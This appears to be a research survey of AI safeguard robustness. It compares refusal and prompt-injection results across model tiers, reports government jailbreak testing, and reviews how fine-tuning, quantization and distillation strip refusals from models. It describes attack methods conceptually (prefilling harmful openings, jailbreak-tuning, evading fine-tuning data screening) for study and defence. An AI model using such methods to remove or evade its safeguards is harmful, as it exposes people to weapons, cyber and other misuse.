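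The large gap is between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. It would be easy to attribute this to the threshold, since Haiku 4.5 was an ASL-2 model and Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1. But results from 2025 point to the model's generation instead. On an earlier version of the coding test, with 49 harmful requests, Haiku 4.5 refused 69.4% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 66.9%. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 under the stricter ASL-3 standard, and it did no better. (ASL-3 protections were mainly a response to weapons risks, so there was no strong reason to expect better refusals in coding.)

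Haiku 4.5, a below-threshold model, responded harmlessly to 99.4% of single harmful requests across many subjects, compared with 99.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% for the larger Opus 4.1. Most of its few failures were on scientific topics, including biological and radiological weapons, the domain that the threshold concerns. On these topics it occasionally gave high-level information and seemed to assume an academic purpose. Anthropic judged that the information was not detailed enough to be useful for harm.

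Model size matters more for prompt injection. Attackers were about seven times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against the smaller Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5. Most of Haiku's weakness was in operating a computer through the screen, where attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for other tool use and 0.2% for coding. Haiku 5.5 is therefore nearly as well protected as Opus 5.5 when used only to write code, but not when it operates websites.

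Anthropic also tested the models against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier Claude models. Fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded against Haiku 5.5, compared with 58% on coding tasks and 19% on computer use for Haiku 4.5. The attacker's training may have made it more effective against older models, which could explain part of this gap.

System-level safeguards can matter more than model size. When Anthropic added safety instructions to its coding product, Haiku 4.5's refusal rate on the 49 harmful requests rose from 69.4% to 99.2%, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's 95.5%. But with the same instructions, Haiku helped with only 87.7% of permitted requests, while Sonnet helped with all of them. In a separate test of injection attacks on computer use, classifiers raised the share of attacks that Haiku 4.5 withstood from 72.2% to 92.4%, while Sonnet 4.5's share rose only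 from 78.0% to 82.6%.

### How the tests age

Haiku 4.5 scored 100% on an older test of malicious coding and 69.4% on another that Anthropic had revised to cover more kinds of harm. The revised test revealed weaknesses that the older one had missed. Anthropic published both scores in the same document.

The same thing happened more slowly with prompt injection. At its release, Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among 25 model variants on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A year later, attackers succeeded against it 83.2% of the time on the newer one. The benchmarks differ, so the results are not directly comparable. But the decline fits the findings of CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, which calls this kind of attack agent hijacking. CAISI found that tests must keep adapting because new red-teaming can expose weaknesses in a system that withstands known attacks.

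The launch-day refusal score of an older below-threshold model gradually becomes less informative, even if nobody changes the model. Attackers improve, and developers concentrate their retesting and repairs on newer releases.

### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI tested Sol, Terra and Luna on the same sets. Each figure below is the share of replies that did not break its policies.

| Category | Sol | Terra | Luna |
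|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Hate | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Sexual content | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Gore | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Biology, severe | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
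| Biology, dual use | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% |

Luna matches or beats Sol in eight of the ten categories. Most of the differences are too small to mean much. The extremism scores, for example, could come from as few as 53 prompts, with Sol failing two and the other models one each. The smaller models look clearly worse only on gore, where Sol also scored below GPT-5.5's 80.0%.

Terra scored 98.7% and Luna 98.6% on refusing prohibited cybersecurity requests in prompts from real traffic, compared with 98.1% for Sol. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 94.7% of Terra's messages and 90.5% of Luna's stayed within policy, compared with 85.6% for the July version of Sol.

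Among OpenAI's models, resistance to prompt injection does not rise steadily with size. When attackers planted instructions in search results and the output of other tools, Terra resisted 94.6% of the attacks, Sol 91.0% and Luna 89.7%. The older flagship GPT-5.4 resisted only 69.7%, and GPT-5.1 42.3%. Here too, a new small model resisted these attacks better than a large one from a few generations earlier.

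The smaller models are worse at avoiding accidents. OpenAI measured how often its models avoided overwriting a user's changes while completing coding work. The rates were 83% for Sol, 81% for Terra and 73% for Luna. Avoiding damage to someone's files requires keeping track of a complicated task, which takes more capability than declining a request. That may also be why Haiku 5.5 keeps up with Opus 5.5 on refusals but falls behind on prompt injections, where it must work out which of many instructions came from the user.

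### Experts against the whole system

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.6 with its safeguards running. It found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing up to the July 2026 launch, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public tests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported attack, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

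OpenAI showed the testers the exact wording of its policies, its safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what its classifiers had flagged. Criminals would not have this help and would probably take much longer. OpenAI does not specify which of the three models the institute attacked, so these tests cannot show whether Luna is weaker than Sol.

OpenAI's own automated search suggests more clearly that blocking provided most of the protection. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, it initially solved 10.0% under the jailbreak, then 0% after further repairs.

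The trained refusals did almost nothing to stop this attack, but the system-level safeguards blocked it. A hosted model with equally good refusals but no monitor could have failed completely against the same jailbreak. The 0% result covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. Four private red-teaming companies also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it addressed all of their findings before launch, but UK AISI still expected more jailbreaks.

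### Ten minutes or seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, though the effort required varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse from one leading system. Doing the same to another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack.

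The improvement was uneven across developers and types of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of UK AISI's testing team, compared the latest models from different developers. Some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Within a single model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took around five hours, while those for other harmful categories took about 10 minutes. UK AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

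The difference in protection between domains matters for everyday harms such as fraud, which the capability thresholds do not cover. A system can have excellent protection against biological misuse because its developer built special classifiers for it, yet comply with harmful requests on other subjects almost immediately. A below-threshold model without those classifiers may comply that quickly on every subject.

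Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking. His team has attacked models professionally for two years and has a stock of working methods. A novice would need far longer to break the system that took the team seven hours, but perhaps not the one that took 10 minutes, because that attack was already public.

### Developers with lighter safeguards

In September 2025, CAISI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

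The American set was not limited to flagships, since it included GPT-5-mini, a small hosted model, and gpt-oss, an open-weight one. The comparison calls for some caution because CAISI did the work under a government plan to evaluate "adversary AI" and the announcement celebrates American dominance. American companies may also have already trained their models against the single common jailbreak used. But the DeepSeek results of Struppek and his co-authors, which come from outside government, support the same conclusion.

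One of the three jailbreaks used by Struppek and colleagues was already public. Someone had written it for DeepSeek-V3.2, V4-Pro's predecessor, and it worked on V4-Pro every time without changes. They ran it through DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could have added a filter against a known attack. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

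Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar problems. Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reported for the BBC that the security company Mindgard had jailbroken two versions, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, in July. The models gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations. "Once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic," said Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan. Moonshot began an internal review and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. The finding shows that a broad jailbreak exists, but not how often it succeeds or whether the advice would have worked.

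UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance does not establish that an answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. This caution applies to most jailbreak tests. It matters more for weaker models, and it is the main reason developers give for protecting below-threshold models less.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off system-level safeguards to measure the full capabilities of American hosted models. Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the most capable of these models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while they reached 28.5. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks, while they did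 so in 20 on average.

Kimi is well behind the frontier, but it completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real company would be harder to attack. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own once someone gives it a foothold.

Anthropic's chart of results on the Gray Swan benchmark also includes the open-weight models Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Anthropic did not test these three on operating a computer through the screen, where Haiku 5.5 did worst, so their overall scores are not directly comparable with Claude's and are probably better than they would be with that test included.

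*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes an earlier competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with at least one success against every model. The researchers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. If this holds among models from the same developer, an attack developed against a well-defended flagship may also work on the developer's less robust models without extra effort.

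### Effort against capability

UK AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much a developer invests in its defences, and only slightly to how capable the model is. It compared models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that more capable models did a bit better, and that GPQA is a flawed measure of capability.

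The low correlation weakens the case that capability explains robustness, but it doesn't prove that developer effort does, since nobody has measured effort directly. Inferring effort from a model's robustness risks circular reasoning. Better evidence comes from cases in which capability stayed fixed. The same model took five hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on other subjects, and Haiku 4.5 withstood many more injections once Anthropic put classifiers around it.

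UK AISI points out that some domains are easier to defend because they have few legitimate uses, so a developer can block more requests without frustrating legitimate users. Biology safeguards may have benefited from this as well as from extra work. Extra work also does not guarantee success. OpenAI described its testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release, but UK AISI's testers still found cyber jailbreaks within hours.

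According to UK AISI, a capable model may be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. A small model guarded by its flagship's monitor should have less of this problem, so Luna may be better protected against this attack than Sol.

Capability and robustness are only weakly linked, so a small model below the thresholds can still be hard to misuse, as Haiku 5.5 and Luna demonstrate. But both inherited safeguards and training methods from companies that were protecting more dangerous models. UK AISI lists developers' decisions about which systems get their most advanced safeguards among the causes of the variation it found, and capability thresholds are meant to guide those decisions. Capability may therefore have little direct effect on robustness but still determine which models developers work hardest to protect.

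## Fine-tuning experiments on safeguard loss

UK AISI and the other testers of hosted models could change only what they sent to a model. Someone who downloads the weights can change the model itself, and a customer who pays a provider for fine-tuning can do so to a lesser degree. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can remove most of a model's refusals while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Most of these experiments use open-weight models with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) or fewer. These models are far less capable than those OpenAI and Anthropic now place above their first thresholds.

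### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. A reply that opens with "I cannot" will nearly always continue as a refusal, because sentences that open this way usually do so in ordinary writing. Refusal training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment".

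Suppose that h is a harmful answer to a request x, that h₁ is its first token, and that h₂ is all the rest. The probability that the model writes the answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor can stay close to 1, in which case the model will readily finish a harmful answer once it has been started. The knowledge needed to write the answer is still in the weights.

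Qi and colleagues tested this account on Llama-2 and Gemma, open-weight model families from Meta and Google. They compared each base model, which had no safety training, with the chat version that the developer had trained to refuse. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 test requests, and the chat version gave none. Starting the base model's replies with the first few words of a refusal achieved most of this reduction without safety training, lowering the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording.

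They also measured where in a reply the two versions differ, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as their predictions become more different. In harmful answers, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. As the account predicts, starting a harmful answer for the chat version of Llama-2 often bypassed its refusals. The model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of such an answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

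Fine-tuning on harmful examples altered the model's predictions most at these same early positions. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after a few updates to the weights. Qi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a constraint that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original. The share of harmful replies reached 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after a full run without the constraint. This is better evidence than the divergence measurements because it shows that protecting the opening tokens prevents most of the safeguard loss. But whoever fine-tunes the model must choose to apply the constraint, so it cannot protect open weights from an attacker.

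Developers trained only the opening of the model's replies unintentionally. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals have no reason to begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening to learn from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why training has little effect on the later tokens of a refusal. Once a refusal is under way, even the base model can predict the rest with confidence, so training has little error to correct. They assume that the base model gives each late token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small, and prove that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then smaller than C√(2ε), where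 C is a constant. This gradient determines how strongly training can change the predictions, so the training signal disappears as ε approaches zero. Real models meet the assumption only loosely. The measured probabilities were around 0.5, which is high for open-ended text but well short of certainty, so the proof explains the tendency but its size has to be measured experimentally.

### Limits of the account

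Training can make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the retrained model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. It also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safeguards, though often less completely, so deeper refusals are not necessarily durable.

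More recent training methods also affect later parts of the reply. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports large changes throughout the answer to a harmful request. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that reordering the training examples made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, citing Qi and colleagues, whose direct evidence comes from models now several generations old. Developers of the newest hosted models may have extended safety training further into the reply.

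The position of the refusal is only part of the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the response harmful, even after many safe tokens. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that some fine-tuning attacks succeed even when a defender protects the opening words.

Some evidence also suggests that models still internally distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones after they have stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this distinction becomes easier to detect in a model's internal activity as the reply gets longer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment holds in selected models and settings, and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

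*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists three explanations besides the one about early tokens: safety depends on a small share of the parameters, models revert towards their much larger original training, and some fine-tuning data resembles the safety data closely enough to override it. These could all be partly true, and each would suggest that changing a refusal takes far less training than teaching a model new science.

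### The first demonstrations

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main hosted models, on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The share of test requests that received replies rated most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on ten examples raised that share from 0.3% to 50.0%. Safeguards also weakened for kinds of request that the training data had not covered.

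Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarise three similar results that other groups reported at about the same time. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of a much larger model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 in computing costs. Yang and colleagues used roughly a hundred examples to undo safety training, which they called "shadow alignment". Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service.

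These studies showed that the attack is possible and cheap. They were less useful for comparing models, because each group chose its own data, training settings and measure of harm. A model could look resistant simply because the researchers had picked settings that worked poorly on it.

### Forty attempts per attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied a common test to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering. For nearly every pairing of attack and model, they ran 40 trials with different training settings, and an automated search chose later settings based on earlier results.

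Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material. Two are straightforward, one changing all of the weights and the other training a small add-on. A third uses another language, and the other three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak. The seventh attack disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights. The last two are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, included to measure accidental damage.

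The main measure is the harmfulness score from a test called StrongREJECT. It runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied with a harmful request, how specific the reply was and how convincing it sounded. Like compliance rates in jailbreak tests, it does not show whether the reply was correct.

Heavy fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it may comply with any request but give useless answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested each tampered model on a sample of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They discarded any run that scored more than 10% below the untouched model and reported the highest harmfulness score among the remaining runs.

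The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that the untouched model scores 0.50 on MMLU-Pro, which puts the cutoff at 0.45, and that four of the runs come out like this:

| Invented run | Harmfulness score | MMLU-Pro score | Change from original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.20 | −60% | Discarded |
| B | 0.88 | 0.44 | −12% | Discarded |
| C | 0.84 | 0.46 | −8% | Reported |
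| D | 0.61 | 0.51 | +2% | Kept, but lower than C |

The model's result for this attack is 0.84. The rule allows a loss of at most 10% of the original score, so run B fails although it lost only six percentage points. With a 20% limit, the cutoff would be 0.40 and the result 0.88. The real scores also rose when Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20%, most noticeably for two of the small Qwen3 models. Run A also has real counterparts. With no limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before fine-tuning.

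The rule describes an attacker who tries many settings and keeps the best. An attacker who tried only one would usually do worse. But 40 trials take little compute for small models, and an attacker could run more.

### Every model gave way

The worst score of each of the 21 models exceeded 0.74, and the models largely kept their general ability. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Even the averages across the malicious attacks were between 0.82 and 0.85, so an attacker did not need to find one particular method.

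A form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84. But full fine-tuning averaged 0.82, the small add-on 0.81, and the weakest of the six harmful fine-tuning attacks 0.76. These small differences suggest that the refusals themselves are weak and that the choice of fine-tuning technique matters little. The attack on internal representations was much less effective than fine-tuning against the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. This may be partly because it was the only attack without a 40-trial search, which was omitted because each run took so much compute.

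The models had quite different scores before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64, so it already answered many harmful requests, and tampering raised its score to 0.90. A high final score can therefore reflect weak refusals at release as well as the loss of strong ones.

In a smaller follow-up with 30 trials per attack, refusals were no harder to remove from larger models. Under harmful fine-tuning with an add-on, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Under jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. Two larger models and two attacks are too few to establish a general rule about size, and the very large open-weight models of 2026 may behave differently.

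The smallest models looked slightly safer after tampering. Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two models refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. A low harmfulness score is therefore not evidence that a small model's safeguards held.

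### Opposite results in Llama 3 and Qwen3

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and includes training to refuse harmful requests. It seemed to leave some resistance to tampering in Qwen3, but after tampering, the post-trained versions of Llama 3 were more harmful than the base models. The table gives average scores across the malicious attacks, from a second scoring model that Hossain and colleagues used to check their results.

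| Model | Base version after tampering | Post-trained version after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

(The second scorer is stricter than the main one, which gave the post-trained Llama 3 8B an average of 0.85. Scores from the two are not interchangeable, but they agree on the direction of the effect in both families.)

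Much of the contrast comes from the quality of the answers. After tampering, both versions of Llama 3 8B refused about 10% of requests, but the post-trained version followed instructions better and so wrote more specific and convincing harmful replies. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the post-trained version refused more often (15% compared with 9%), and its harmful answers were a little worse. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the two versions refused almost equally often.

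Hossain and colleagues say only that such differences may exist. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has not described its safety training in enough detail to explain them. A developer could not safely infer from either family that more post-training will make its own release harder to tamper with.

### Models trained to resist

Five of the 21 models were variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to keep refusing under attack. The methods were ReFAT, Representation Routing, CRL, TAR and LAT. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that each method's inventors had published, so poor reimplementation cannot explain the results.

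Four of the five defenses did little against malicious tampering. CRL, one of the two that showed any improvement, had the same average score as the undefended model across the malicious attacks (0.85) and a slightly better worst score (0.87, compared with 0.88). It helped a little against accidental safeguard loss, averaging 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

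TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12. After tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before tampering, its MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 0.24, which is still a large loss. Few developers would release a model that had lost this much capability, and some of its apparent safety may be the same vagueness that lowered the smallest models' scores.

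Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average malicious scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B within 0.04 of the undefended results. TAR cut the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The CTRL result may not reflect the method itself, because plain fine-tuning on the same mixture of data did similar damage.

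Some of these defences were built for weaker attacks, so the researchers also tried a much milder attack and tuned two of the defences against it. Booster then cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness. These defences might be useful against careless or half-hearted tampering, but someone with the weights can train for longer.

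TamperBench covers only safeguards that work through refusal, so it does not measure how well the protection from training-data filtering survives.

### Accidental loss through ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model want a better customer-service assistant or a tool for summarising documents, but they can unintentionally make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions and answers. The rate of severely harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

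The size of the loss varies widely with the model and the task. In the later study by Qi, Panda and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries raised its share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on database queries raised it to 15.4%, and training on grade-school mathematics to only 3.3%. The equivalent Gemma model stayed below 3% on all three tasks. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises work showing that the choice of harmless examples also affects how much safety a model loses.

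The problem looks no smaller in recent measurements. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) started with models that complied with none of the harmful requests in its test. After fine-tuning on a small harmless dataset, they complied with more than half. Training only on the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training did less damage than training on a random selection, but compliance still exceeded 52%.

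This suggests that harmless data can weaken safety without pushing against it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) report a compatible result in *SafeGrad*, which compared the direction in which a customer's data moves the weights with the direction that preserves safety. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), harmless data scored 0.02, so the two directions were almost unrelated. Entirely harmful data scored −0.16. General drift in the weights may be enough to undo a refusal that depended on a narrow change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) cites a compatible finding by Zhang and Wu that safety behaviour degrades more readily than other abilities during fine-tuning.

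Accidental safeguard loss is nonetheless much milder than the loss caused by attacks. In TamperBench, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Even the 0.35 comes from a search for the most damaging settings, which an ordinary developer has no reason to conduct. But accidental loss may go unnoticed, because a developer who checks that the new model does its job has no particular reason to test how it responds to harmful requests.

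### Compressed copies

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model can run on a cheaper machine. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size of the usual 16-bit original. Many people who run a model on a laptop or phone use such a copy, often made by a third party. The developer may never have tested that copy for safety.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed copies of six small models with less compressed versions. In nine copies, output quality stayed level or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, with the largest drop in a copy of Llama-3.2-1B. Someone who checked only output quality would have approved all nine.

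The compression method mattered more than the number of bits. GGUF is a file format common on personal computers, and AWQ and GPTQ are methods of compressing models to 4 bits.

| Compression | Copies tested | Copies with a hidden loss of refusals | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
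| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

(The last column relies on a language model to decide what counts as a refusal, so its figures differ somewhat from those of Kadadekar's main measure.)

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested 4-bit copies of three small models in November. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but the copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had not become better at telling the two apart. A different test measured how often a model continued a harmful reply that had already begun. Qwen2.5-3B did so more often after compression, by 6.2 points according to an automated judge and by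 19.4 according to human labels, though with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Random changes to the weights, matched in size to the rounding error, shifted behaviour in either direction, and their effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the real rounding error reversed the estimated effect. So the outcome depends on the exact pattern of rounding in a particular copy, which nobody can infer from its size or general quality.

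The two studies seem to disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Its refusal rate fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, but the model became more cautious in Kaya's main copy. Both results can be right because the studies used different compression software and prompts. The common 4-bit GGUF format caused little change in either study. Both studies conclude that each compressed copy needs its own safety test.

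The person running a model can change how often it refuses requests without altering its weights, by compressing the cache of intermediate results it keeps during a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that refusal rates barely moved with an 8-bit cache but fell sharply with a 2-bit cache in most of the models tested, from 72.8% to 13.4% for Gemma-2-9B. Compression this extreme would probably damage other abilities too, so a user is more likely to notice.

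### Distilled and merged models

A distilled model learns from a larger model's sample answers. Answers chosen to teach mathematics or coding may contain few refusals, so the distilled model could plausibly have weaker safeguards. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues from the same year as confirming at scale that distillation and further post-training degrade safety. The evidence that distillation weakens safeguards is much thinner than the evidence for fine-tuning or quantization.

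The case that merging (combining the weights of several models into one) affects safeguards rests mostly on analogy with fine-tuning. Toh and Jain include merging among the changes that separate a downloaded copy from the model its developer tested, but the evidence they cite for the weakness of the developer's tests comes from fine-tuning. If one of the merged models has lost its refusals, the combined model might inherit the loss, or another of the merged models might partly make up for it.

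These gaps matter because OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for distilled, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below its High capability threshold, and the experiments show that such a version can refuse far less than its parent even when it is no more capable.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

A provider that fine-tunes a hosted model for a customer receives the data, controls the training and runs the finished model. It can therefore act at several points where the publisher of open weights cannot.

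Providers screen fine-tuning data before training, and this screening has improved. In 2023, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all 100 of the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. The company's general moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged every example when given the usage policy and asked to judge them, so much better screening was already possible. Less than two years later, OpenAI blocked a plainly harmful dataset that Kazdan and colleagues tried to use on GPT-4o. Kazdan and colleagues still got past the screening on hosted models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI paid them a bounty for reporting the weakness.

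A provider can also change the training itself, most simply by mixing examples of refusals into the customer's data. In the 2023 experiments, this cut the rate of severely harmful replies after an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. It also reduced accidental safeguard loss, lowering the rate after training on Alpaca from 31.8% to roughly 20%.

Later methods do better in tests by their inventors. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on customer data mixed with varying amounts of harmful material. Without protection, the model gave unsafe replies to an average of 49% of harmful requests. Adding refusals to the data lowered the average to 23%, but this worked less well as the harmful share grew. SafeGrad, which removes the part of each update that works against safety, kept the average at 4%. Accuracy on the customer's task was 93.7% with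 SafeGrad and 94.3% without protection. The test used openly harmful material, and data written to get around the defence could be harder to handle.

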